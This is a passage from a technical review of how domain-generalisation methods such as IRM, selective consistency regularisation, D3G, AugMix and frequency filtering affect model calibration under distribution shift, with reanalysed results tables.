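In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result for linear classifiers. In their model, each input is the sum of a stable signal, a spurious signal and random noise, and there are many more inputs than training examples. The strength and direction of the spurious signal differ between two training domains. For some problems of this kind, any method that fits every training example with a margin has at least a 99% chance of learning a classifier that is wrong at least half the time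 for some strength of the spurious signal. This is true even of methods that are given each example's domain.

Classifiers that fit all the training data and ignore the cue exist in this setting, but no method can reliably find them from the data. With so many inputs, any useful classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples. To fit them all, it must give substantial weight to examples from the domain with the strong cue, so it also picks up the cue. *Malign Overfitting* lists calibration on several subsets of the data among the goals that a learned classifier fails to meet when it fits all the training data.

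A method can avoid this failure by imposing invariance later, on separate data. The two-stage method in *Malign Overfitting* trains a classifier for each of two domains on half of the data, then uses the other half to find the best weighted combination of the classifiers. Suppose the cue is as strong as the stable signal in the first classifier and half as strong in the second. Subtracting half of the first classifier from the second removes the cue and keeps half of the stable signal. The second stage chooses only two weights, so it can't memorise the data.

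Simulations with 900 training examples matched the theory. With few inputs, IRMv1 and four other methods for reducing reliance on spurious features were more robust than ERM. As the number of inputs grew, these five methods fitted the training data perfectly and lost most of their advantage, while the two-stage method stayed robust. In a test on Waterbirds, a penalty on differences in error rates between backgrounds stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit every training image. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average at every model size.

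The theorem and the Waterbirds test suggest that adding a penalty such as CLOvE's to ordinary training may achieve little if the network can memorise its data. This is only indirect evidence about a deep network's calibration, because the theorem covers linear classifiers and the Waterbirds test measured error rates.

### Calibration in the unseen domain

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares ERM with five versions of IRM. It reports ECE in both the training domains and the unseen one, which the CLOvE experiments did not. On Colored MNIST, ERM was much worse calibrated after the colours reversed. IRMv1 and three other versions had fairly low calibration errors that were similar before and after the reversal, and a stronger IRMv1 penalty gave a lower ECE in the reversed domain.

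The results were less favourable to IRMv1 on three other datasets, which contain rotated digits, pictures in different styles, and photographs from different collections. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early so that all the methods had similar accuracy in the unseen domain, and calculated how much the ECE varied between domains. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, unseen domain (%) | Variance of ECE between domains |
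|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| Pareto IRM | 75.5 | 17.0 |
| Information-bottleneck IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 |

The corresponding standard deviations are about 3.7 points for ERM, 5.6 for IRMv1 and 3.1 for information-bottleneck IRM, which adds a penalty on the variance of the network's features to the IRMv1 penalty. The poor average for IRMv1 comes mostly from the photograph collections. With only three training runs per method, some of the differences are well within the noise. For ERM on the pictures in different styles, the variance was 19.9 with an uncertainty of 17.4.

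A model that is overconfident by 10 points in every domain has zero variance in its calibration error, so low variance doesn't mean good calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma still count such a model as a success because it is invariant. They report that, in practice, models with equal errors across domains usually had small errors.

However, their measure assumes that models are overconfident in every domain, because ECE does not record whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The pooled predictor for the coloured digits violates that assumption. Its signed gaps in the two training domains are −4.3 and +4.3 points, which shows that it relies on colour, but its ECE is the same in both, so the variance is zero.

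## Machine bearings, phones and patients: consistency between similar domains

Consistency regularisation compares the predictions of different domains with each other, whereas CLOvE compares the predictions in each training domain with that domain's labels. Zhang, Ragab and Foo (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Selective Consistency Regularization for Time Series Classification*, applied consistency regularisation to time series, such as vibration readings from a machine, and only between domains that resemble each other. They claim that agreement between the predictions of similar domains keeps a model from overfitting to the spurious features of individual domains and becoming overconfident as a result. Their models had a lower ECE than models trained with ERM on all three datasets, but higher accuracy can explain most of the largest improvement.

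### The penalty

For each training domain and each class, the method averages the logits of the examples. It then adds the squared distances between these averages to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{d,\,d'} w(d, d') \sum_{\ell} \bigl\| \bar g_{d,\ell} - \bar g_{d',\ell} \bigr\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\bar g_{d,\ell}$ is the mean logit vector for class $\ell$ in domain $d$, $w(d,d')$ is the weight given to a pair of domains, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

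Suppose a network sorts bearings into "faulty" and "healthy". On faulty bearings, its mean logits are 6 and 0 for machine A and 4 and 0 for machine B, so the squared distance between the two means is 4. Perhaps the network is more confident on machine A because a hum on that machine happens to accompany the fault. Relying less on the hum would bring the means closer together and lower the penalty. The claim about overconfidence rests on this reasoning.

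Zhang and colleagues compare only the average logits. They also tried comparing the whole distribution of logits, but this was less accurate on machine bearings when similarity was taken from metadata (83.1%, against 87.1% for the averages). Accuracy was 85.4% when they applied the penalty to the network's internal features and 82.5% when they applied it to the probabilities. They suggest that features have too many dimensions to align well, and that probabilities vary too little between domains.

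### Which domains have to agree

The weights determine which domains the method treats as similar. Engineers can sort the domains into groups if they have metadata describing them, such as sensor locations. Each pair within a group of $n$ domains gets a weight of $1/(2n)$, and pairs from different groups get zero. This is equivalent to pulling each domain's averages towards the centre of its group.

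Without metadata, the method estimates similarity during training. Every 100 steps it finds each domain's nearest neighbour, which is the domain whose mean logits are closest for the largest number of classes. It gives that pair the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\bar g_{d,\ell} - \bar g_{d',\ell}\|^2}{2\xi^2}\right)$$

where $L$ is now the number of classes and $\xi$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With $\xi = 1$, averages one unit apart get a weight of 0.61 and averages three units apart get 0.01. Each training step treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by pushing two domains apart until their weight vanished.

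The method also alters the training data. At each step it has a 50% chance of changing a domain's time series by shifting their mean, rescaling them or replacing about a tenth of the readings with the mean. Each domain gets its own alteration, to imitate conditions that might arise later. For the phone and patient data, Zhang and colleagues used only a mild rescaling, because sudden changes can make someone standing still look active.

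### Three datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on these tasks:

- Bearings: vibration readings from a rotating machine show either a healthy bearing or one of nine faults. The eight domains combine two locations on the machine, the drive end and the fan end, with four loads.
- HHAR: accelerometer readings from phones show one of six activities, such as sitting or cycling. The twelve domains combine three users with four phone models.
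- MIMIC-III: 24 hours of vital signs are used to predict whether a hospital patient will die there. The four domains are age groups.

They tested on each domain in turn after training on the others, with three random seeds. For each method they tried 20 random settings and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. They also ran two harder tests, one with only the drive-end domains and one with only the first user's phones, so that the target's load or phone model never appeared in training.

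All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is calculated from the paper's published figures and does not appear in the paper. The next part explains the calculation.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | ERM | 82.2 | 14.2 | 96.4 |
| | Consistency, metadata | 87.9 | 9.2 | 97.1 |
| | Consistency, learned similarity | 89.1 | 6.2 | 95.3 |
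| Bearings, drive end only | ERM | 91.0 | 5.2 | 96.2 |
| | Consistency, learned similarity | 94.8 | 3.1 | 97.9 |
| HHAR | ERM | 87.5 | 6.0 | 93.5 |
| | Consistency, metadata | 88.5 | 4.1 | 92.6 |
| | Consistency, learned similarity | 88.5 | 4.9 | 93.4 |
| HHAR, first user only | ERM | 77.8 | 14.6 | 92.4 |
| | Consistency, learned similarity | 78.3 | 13.4 | 91.7 |
| MIMIC-III | ERM | 78.4 (AUC) | 7.6 | – |
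| | Consistency, learned similarity | 79.1 (AUC) | 6.4 | – |

ECE was lower than with ERM in all seven comparisons. That consistency is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviations, and some differences are about one point.

The samples are also smaller than they look. Each Bearings domain has 4,000 examples, but these are overlapping windows of 4,096 readings. Each window starts 290 readings after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 93% of their readings. If the windows for a class come from one recording, they cover about ten seconds of vibration. In MIMIC-III, the youngest age group has 328 patients. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 5 points by chance if that many patients were spread evenly over the bins.

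The MIMIC-III figures are also limited because Zhang and colleagues discarded survivors until patients who had died made up half of the sample. A model calibrated on that mix would overestimate the risk of death in an ordinary hospital population, where most patients survive.

### How much of the improvement is accuracy

Zhang and colleagues do not report mean confidence, but their accuracy and ECE figures give an upper bound. ECE is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin.

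The paper compares 15 methods on Bearings. Their accuracy ranges from 49.0% to 89.1%, a spread of about 40 points. Accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper limit on a method's average confidence, ranges only from 93.4% to 99.2%, a spread of about 6 points. One would expect this if the methods were all about equally confident on the new domain and differed mainly in how often they were right.

If all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell by 1.1 points with learned similarity, where the ECE fell by 8.0 points and accuracy rose by 6.9. With metadata, the ECE fell by 5.0 points and accuracy rose by 5.7, so mean confidence rose by 0.7 points under the same assumption. The assumption is plausible for ERM, which has an ECE of 14 points, but less so at 6 points, where underconfident bins could make up a larger share of the error.

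On HHAR, there is some sign that metadata improves calibration beyond what the gain in accuracy explains. Using metadata lowered the ECE by 1.9 points and raised accuracy by 1.0. The most useful comparison is with RSC, which trains a network to learn more varied features by hiding the ones it relies on most. RSC had almost the same accuracy as selective consistency with metadata (88.4% against 88.5%) but a higher ECE (5.3% against 4.1%).

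The MIMIC-III results allow a similar comparison, although the sum can't be computed without accuracy. CORAL-DG, which matches the means and covariances of features across all domains, had an AUC of 79.0% and an ECE of 7.5%, while selective consistency had an AUC of 79.1% and an ECE of 6.4%. The two methods ranked patients about equally well, so better ranking does not explain the lower ECE. The advantage is about one point in both comparisons, which could be chance given the sample sizes and the missing standard deviations.

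### The penalty or the altered data

The complete method combines the penalty with altered training data, and ERM has neither. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately, but they report only accuracy for these tests. These are the results on Bearings:

| | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Penalty, metadata | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Penalty, learned similarity | 86.8% | 89.1% |

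Altering the data alone raised accuracy by 4.3 points. If the upper limit on confidence had stayed at ERM's 96.4%, the ECE would have been about 10% without any penalty, close to the 9.2% that the complete method reached with metadata. This projection is rough, since altering the data may also change confidence, but it means the published ECEs can't be credited to the penalty alone.

A separate test varied the grouping of the Bearings domains, on unaltered data:

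| Groups | What each group contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One domain, so no penalty (ERM) | 82.2% |
| 4 | Two loads at the same location | 84.4% |
| 2 | All four loads at the same location | 87.1% |
| 1 | All domains | 85.6% |

Grouping domains by location worked best, as Zhang and colleagues expected, and gained 4.9 points over ERM. But aligning all eight domains gained 3.4 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on choosing similar domains.

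The random-neighbour test replaced each domain's nearest neighbour with a random one. With a fixed weight of 1, accuracy was 84.9% for nearest neighbours and 80.9% for random ones. This supports choosing similar domains, but it is hard to reconcile with the grouping test, where a penalty on every pair of domains, similar or not, improved on ERM. With distance-based weights, accuracy was 83.2% for nearest neighbours and 81.2% for random ones. But $\xi$ was only 0.1, which makes the weight almost zero once averages differ by half a unit, so the penalty may have had little effect in either case. If so, differences of a point or two may be ordinary variation between training runs.

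The method seems to have no published replication, and no later test seems to report ECE with and without this penalty while keeping everything else the same. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also aligns only comparable groups of time series, sorted by frequency pattern. However, the "calibration" in its title is an adjustment of signal strength, so its results concern accuracy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, lists as an open question whether agreement between views or models can stand in for calibration.

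One way to separate the two effects is to use consistency only to choose a temperature, because temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2024) takes this approach.

### Why not align every domain

Zhang and colleagues are selective because domains can carry different information about the class. Forcing predictions to agree across all domains can remove information that is useful in some of them, an effect known as negative transfer.

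An experiment with artificial signals, each either square or sawtooth-shaped, illustrates this. In two training domains, the shape appears on one channel only. In the third training domain and the target domain, square signals also appear on a second channel. Selective consistency aligned the first two domains but not the third, so the model could keep using the second channel. The model's average error (risk) in the target domain was 0.111, compared with 0.399 and 0.333 for two methods that align all three training domains.

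The second channel helps here because the target domain happens to share it. If the channel were misleading in the target domain, a model that kept it would do worse. The example therefore supports keeping cues that only some domains have, but the claim about overconfidence depends on discarding them.

The Bearings results are better evidence that dissimilar domains can do harm. On the four drive-end domains, ERM averaged 81.6% when trained on data from both ends of the machine and 91.0% when trained on drive-end data alone. Selective consistency trained on both ends averaged about 90% on the same domains. Leaving out the fan-end data therefore helped about as much as the penalty did, although the complete method trained on drive-end data alone did better still, at 94.8%.

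### Agreement without calibration

The penalty compares predictions with other predictions, so it can be zero when the model is badly overconfident. Suppose the model gives logits of 6 for the predicted class and 0 for the other on every example in two domains. The two domains agree exactly, and the model's confidence is 99.8%. If it is right 80% of the time in both, it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points. The cross-entropy loss would penalise this on the training data, unless the network had memorised the labels, but it does not penalise mistakes in an unseen domain.

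*Boundary-weighted logit consistency improves calibration of segmentation networks* (2023), on labelling each pixel of an image, makes the related point that the near-certain predictions favoured by cross-entropy are also consistent.

Comparing averages adds another gap. Suppose that, for one class, every example in domain A has a margin of 2, meaning that the correct logit is 2 higher than the other. In domain B, half of the examples have a margin of 8 and half have a margin of −4. The mean margin is 2 in both, so the penalty can again be zero:

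| | Mean margin | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 2 | 100% | 88% |
| Domain B | 2 | 50% | 99% |

The model is underconfident by 12 points in domain A and overconfident by 49 points in domain B.

When the averages do differ, the penalty can lower confidence directly. Halving all the logits cuts the squared distances to a quarter, so the network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident everywhere. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a study of inputs altered to fool a classifier (adversarial examples), reports signs of this effect with a similar penalty. The researchers suspected that making the logits of ordinary images agree had worked by shrinking them. They then penalised the size of the logits directly, and this did better than pairing on MNIST.

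*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that pairing an image with its altered copy acts much like label smoothing, which trains a network towards less certain labels. This might explain the slightly lower ECE at equal accuracy on HHAR. If so, the benefit would come from smaller logits and would not require the model to drop any spurious cue. Zhang and colleagues' published results include neither the size of the logits nor the mean confidence, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

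Aligning the source and target domains can worsen calibration in domain adaptation, where, unlike in domain generalisation, the training data include unlabelled examples from the target domain. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) tested several adaptation methods on 12 tasks with pictures of everyday objects. Methods that aligned the domains were more accurate than ordinary training on the source domain, but they also had higher ECE. If the models were overconfident, their confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy.

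### When similar domains share a cue

The two-bit version of the coloured digits shows how the penalty could still remove a spurious cue. The pooled predictor's mean margin in favour of the correct class is 1.94 in the training domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1.59 in the one where it agrees 80% of the time. Shape is equally reliable in both domains, so the whole difference comes from colour.

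For a predictor that treats the two classes alike, the penalty is zero only if the predictor ignores colour. A strong enough penalty would make it rely on shape alone, with 75% confidence, and that predictor is calibrated in every domain. Zhang and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, with the metadata weights, the predictor's weight on colour would fall by only about 4% in this example. The penalty would be larger for networks with larger logits, so it could affect them more.

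Comparing only similar domains can also hide differences in how reliable the cue is. Suppose there are four training domains, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in two of them and 70% of the time in the other two. Colour is right 80% of the time overall, so ERM still produces a model that relies on colour more than shape. Each domain's nearest neighbour is the one where colour is equally reliable, so the averages in each pair already match, and the penalty is zero however heavily the model relies on colour. Comparing all four domains would reveal the difference.

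The same problem could arise with the hospital X-rays. Two hospitals that use the same metal tokens and have similar pneumonia rates would look closely related, and a network could make consistent predictions across both while still using the token. Selective consistency can remove a cue that varies within a group of similar domains, but not one that varies only between groups.

### D3G: a predictor for each domain

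Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, also use similarity between domains, but they don't require one predictor to serve all of them. Their method, D3G, trains a shared network with a separate final part, called a head, for each training domain. For an input $x$ from a new domain $t$, it averages the outputs $f^{(d)}(x)$ of the heads, weighted by the similarity $a_{dt}$ between the new domain and each training domain:

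$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

The similarities come from metadata, such as which countries border each other, and a small network refines them during training. D3G therefore needs metadata for the new domain, but no examples from it.

D3G also has a consistency loss. For each training example, it compares the correct label with a weighted average of the predictions from the heads for all the other domains. The loss therefore rises when those heads agree on a wrong answer, which discourages confident mistakes more directly than the penalty of Zhang and colleagues does. Leaving out the example's own head also imitates test time, when a new domain has no head of its own.

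On FMoW, the satellite images that Wald and colleagues also used, D3G classified 39.5% of images correctly in the worst region, compared with 34.9% for ERM. Averaging the heads equally gave 35.3%, and weighting them only by a fixed record of which regions are neighbours gave 39.4%, so that record accounts for nearly all of the gain over equal weights. On a smaller set of images from Asia, using only the similarities that the small network learned from the metadata gave 21.2%, less than the 26.9% from equal weights. Yao and colleagues also found that the consistency loss improved results on FMoW and on predicting whether molecules bind to proteins.

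Yao and colleagues report accuracy for images, squared error for temperature forecasts, and accuracy and AUC for molecules, but they never measure calibration. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same even if every score were far too extreme.

The weights could improve or worsen calibration. Suppose one head gives a class 95% and another gives it 5%. Equal weights produce 50%, as in an ordinary ensemble, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce 77%. The higher confidence is justified if the similar domain is a good guide to the new one. But if the similar domain contains a spurious cue that the new one lacks, the weighting undoes some of the reduction in confidence that the heads' disagreement would have produced.

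### Making the right quantity agree

Dong and colleagues turned their condition for calibration under covariate shift, described earlier with the coloured digits, into a penalty called expectation consistency loss. It compares the average true label probabilities of source and target examples that receive the same confidence. Suppose that, at 90% confidence, the predicted class has an average true probability of 90% in the source domain and 70% in the target domain. The penalty includes this 20-point difference even if the two domains have identical logits.

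The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them with an extra output layer, trained on source labels while the rest of the network stays fixed. It groups predictions by confidence, using smooth boundaries so that gradient descent can work, and weights each group by its share of the target examples. Unlike selective consistency, it needs unlabelled target data.

Dong and colleagues report the change in accuracy alongside the ECE, which makes the effect on calibration much easier to see. Their digit datasets are MNIST, USPS (scanned handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used each dataset in turn as the target and the other two as sources.

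| Target and network | ECE before | ECE after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 8.5% | −0.9 |
| USPS, LeNet-5 | 22.9% | 8.1% | −0.9 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 21.5% | +1.7 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 68.2% | 36.8% | +2.1 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-40 | 80.8% | 38.4% | −1.2 |

Accuracy changed by at most about two points and the ECE fell by 15 to 42 points, so the calibration improvement came almost entirely from changes in confidence. Calibration errors on SVHN remained large, while a comparison method that used target labels reduced the ECE there to about 1% or less.

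Like reweighting, the penalty relies on each input having the same label probabilities in both domains. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, the extra layer would apply the probabilities it had learned from the training labels, so the penalty would be zero and the model would keep its 64-point calibration error.

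## AugMix and frequency filtering: consistency between altered copies of an image

Selective consistency, the method tested on bearings and patients, compares averages over different examples. Other methods compare a model's predictions for several versions of one image, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy. All the versions have the same label, so if a model gives a photograph and its blurred copy identical probabilities, the two predictions have the same confidence and are either both right or both wrong. A model that did this for every image would be exactly as well calibrated on the blurred images as on the originals.

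Training can encourage agreement only on the training images and the alterations that the engineers chose. Experiments are needed to show how far that agreement extends to other changes.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a widely used method of this kind. It makes two altered copies of each training image, each in three steps:

1. Apply three separate chains of alterations to the image. Each chain has one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of tones.
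2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original, again with a random weight.

A long chain of alterations can make an image look unreal, but the blending keeps the copies recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as blur, noise and contrast changes, so those appeared only in testing.

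The training loss adds a penalty for disagreement between the predictions $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the copies:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_k p_{ik}\log\frac{p_{ik}}{M_k}$$

Here $M$ is the average of the three predictions and $k$ runs over the classes. This quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original and one copy but 30% on the other copy. The average is 70% and the divergence is 0.19. With $\lambda = 12$, the value used for AugMix, the penalty is 2.3, while the cross-entropy on the original is only 0.1 if the picture shows a cat. Like the penalty between domains, this penalty does not penalize a mistake that all the predictions share.

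### Calibration on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The table gives averages over the four networks, in percent. AutoAugment alters training images in ways found by automatic search, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network.

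| Method | Accuracy, clean | RMS error, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | RMS error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6 | 5.7 | 71.0 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 13.9 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| AutoAugment | 95.0 | 4.6 | 74.0 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 11.0 | 72.8 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 3.6 | 87.5 | 8.5 |

AugMix lowered the calibration error on corrupted images by 14.5 points and raised accuracy by 16.5 points, so fewer mistakes could explain the whole improvement in calibration. Adversarial training lowered the calibration error by 11 points with almost no gain in accuracy, probably by making the network less confident. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points.

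A more recent comparison suggests that AugMix does change confidence. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AugMix as a baseline for their own method on corrupted images and three WILDS datasets. One of these, iWildCam, tests models on animal photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, AugMix | ECE, AugMix |
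|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 74.1 | 23.5 | 82.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 48.4 | 41.2 | 59.9 | 16.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 86.8 | 12.2 | 71.0 | 17.0 |
| iWildCam | 77.5 | 15.0 | 49.1 | 22.2 |
| FMoW | 52.3 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 48.7 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100, the ECE fell by 25 points while accuracy rose by 11. If the networks were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence fell by about 14 points, so the gain in accuracy accounts for less than half of the fall in ECE. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it accounts for about two thirds.

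On the three real shifts, AugMix worsened calibration and lowered accuracy by 16 to 28 points. The accuracy losses are so large that I suspect the settings were a problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used the defaults from the official AugMix code, which may not suit tissue samples or satellite images. The results are a good reason not to use AugMix unchanged on such data, but they don't show that training for agreement between copies is useless there.

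### What the penalty adds

Training on altered images can help even without the penalty, so Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network on the mixed copies alone. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 73.1% for ordinary training and 88.8% for the full method. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the figures were 60.2%, 46.7% and 64.1%. The penalty therefore accounted for about 2 of the 16 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 4 of the 17 on CIFAR-100. They did not report calibration errors for the networks trained on the mixed copies alone, so it is unknown how much of the calibration gain came from the penalty.

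Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, tested the same penalty with several kinds of alteration on ImageNet. The penalty raised a vision transformer's accuracy with every kind, often by close to 5 points on corrupted images, but had mixed effects on a ResNet-50. They also tested the networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. With the penalty, the transformer classified these images by shape much more often, and the ResNet-50 tended to as well. Training for consistency can thus make a network rely less on a cue, at least when the alterations disturb that cue. The study did not measure calibration.

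The previous section suggested that consistency penalties might work merely by lowering confidence, much as label smoothing does. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence against this for AugMix. Ensembles trained with Mixup were underconfident on clean images, because Mixup trains on blended labels and averaging lowers confidence further. AugMix leaves the labels unchanged, and ensembles trained with it did not become underconfident. On CIFAR-10, an AugMix ensemble had an ECE of 1.0% on clean images and 2.6% on corrupted ones, with 89.5% accuracy on the corrupted images.

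### Filtering out fine detail

Zhang, Xu and colleagues start from the idea that networks often use fine texture or noise as a shortcut, and that a change of domain mostly alters such detail. Their method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, removes fine detail from a random 5% of the training images in each pass through the data. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of the patterns so heavily that most of the fine ones vanish. JPEG compression works the same way. (JPEG compression is also one of the 15 test corruptions, an overlap of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues took care to avoid.)

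The filtered image replaces the original for that pass and keeps its label. No penalty compares the two images, so the method encourages agreement only indirectly.

Filtering tends to make the network underconfident on ordinary images, and the second part of the method is meant to prevent this. At each step it computes the gradient $g_{\text{main}}$ of the classification loss on the mixed images, and the gradient $g_{\text{calib}}$ of a smooth version of the ECE on the unfiltered ones. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a step that lowers the classification loss would raise the calibration loss, so the method removes the conflicting part:

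$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{calib}}}{\|g_{\text{calib}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{calib}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{main}} = (2, -1)$ and $g_{\text{calib}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product is −1 and the result is $(2, 0)$. A small step along it leaves the calibration loss unchanged. This is guaranteed for the training images in the batch, but not for new ones.

These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

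| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.2 | 74.6 | 22.6 |
| Projection only | 95.2 | 2.2 | 74.4 | 18.6 |
| Filtering only | 95.2 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 9.8 |
| Both | 95.0 | 0.7 | 75.2 | 6.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so the differences in ECE come from confidence. Filtering alone gave a mean confidence of about 84% on clean images, where accuracy was 95%. Such low confidence looks better calibrated once corruption reduces accuracy. With the full method, confidence also dropped in response to corruption, from a mean of at least 94% on clean images to at most 82% on corrupted ones. That is a fall of at least 12 points, while accuracy fell by 20.

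However, the method also replaces cross-entropy with dual focal loss, which is designed to discourage both overconfidence and underconfidence. Much of the improvement comes from this change. For a DenseNet on corrupted CIFAR-100, the ECE was 41.2% with cross-entropy, 10.0% with dual focal loss alone and 8.5% with the full method. The full method was also 2.5 points more accurate than dual focal loss alone. For a small pretrained vision transformer, dual focal loss alone had a lower ECE than the full method on all three shifted test sets.

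The pattern is similar for real shifts. On images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, the ECE was 12.2% with ordinary training and 2.7% with dual focal loss. The paper reports two figures for the full method, 2.4% and 1.1%. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the ECE in the unseen style was 36.5% with ordinary training, 22.9% with dual focal loss and 20.4% with the full method, and accuracy was 34% with all three. The filter seems to matter most on iWildCam, where the ECE was 7.0% with dual focal loss and 2.6% with the full method. Filtering without projection also gave 2.6%.

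### What the heat maps show

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to features that stay reliable across domains. They support this with heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the prediction in a few iWildCam photographs. These regions often lie in the background under ordinary training, whereas they lie on the animal with their method.

The maps do not show that the network stopped relying on a spurious cue. They cover only selected examples, and they show which parts of an image the network used but not whether it used texture or shape. A network that had stopped relying on backgrounds should do better in new places, but accuracy on iWildCam was lower with the method (75.2%) than with ordinary training (77.5%). Testing the same animals against plain backgrounds, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Waterbirds, would be much stronger evidence.

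Another experiment in the paper counts against the explanation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze its features and applied their method only to the last layer. The ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 7.1%, almost the same as the 6.8% from training the whole network with the method, so the better calibration didn't require new features. A last layer can still give less weight to a bad feature, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the method probably changed the network's confidence more than the evidence the network used.

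The filter can remove only cues made of fine detail, so it would not remove the colour of a digit or the difference between an ocean and a forest.

### When identical predictions are too strict

Blur can make a cat and a dog look the same. A network must then give both blurred pictures the same prediction, perhaps 50% for each animal, and a strict penalty for differences between copies and originals would pull the predictions for the sharp originals towards 50% too. A well-calibrated network would have high confidence on the originals and low confidence on the copies. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) found that strong alterations also worsened both accuracy and calibration when agreement between copies was used as a confidence score after training.

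Jing, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Order-preserving Consistency Regularization for Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, make a related objection. They argue that it is too strict to demand identical internal features for two different images, and that this makes training harder. Matching only the most probable class is too loose, because a picture of a horse may then look more like a mouse than a donkey after an alteration. Their own method lets the features change but preserves the order of the classes. It treats the altered image's features $z_a$ as a mixture of the original's features $z_o$ and a remainder $z_n$:

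$$z_a = \lambda z_o + (1-\lambda) z_n$$

Training then pushes the remainder towards giving every class the same probability. If training succeeded exactly and the last layer were linear, each logit of the altered image would be $\lambda$ times the original's logit plus a constant shared by all classes. The constant doesn't affect the softmax, so this is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the temperature is 2, which lowered the cat photograph's confidence from 84% to 63% in the first section.

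This could help calibration, since it allows lower confidence on harder images. But $\lambda$ follows a fixed schedule during training, regardless of how much harder the altered images are to classify.

Jing and colleagues did not test this. They evaluated their five tasks using accuracy, error rate and standard segmentation and object detection metrics, none of which measures calibration. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, mean accuracy in the unseen style was 80.6% without a penalty, 82.2% with identical features, 83.7% with matching top classes and 85.5% with their method. The objection is therefore well supported for accuracy, but its consequences for calibration are still theoretical.

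### From copies of an image to domains

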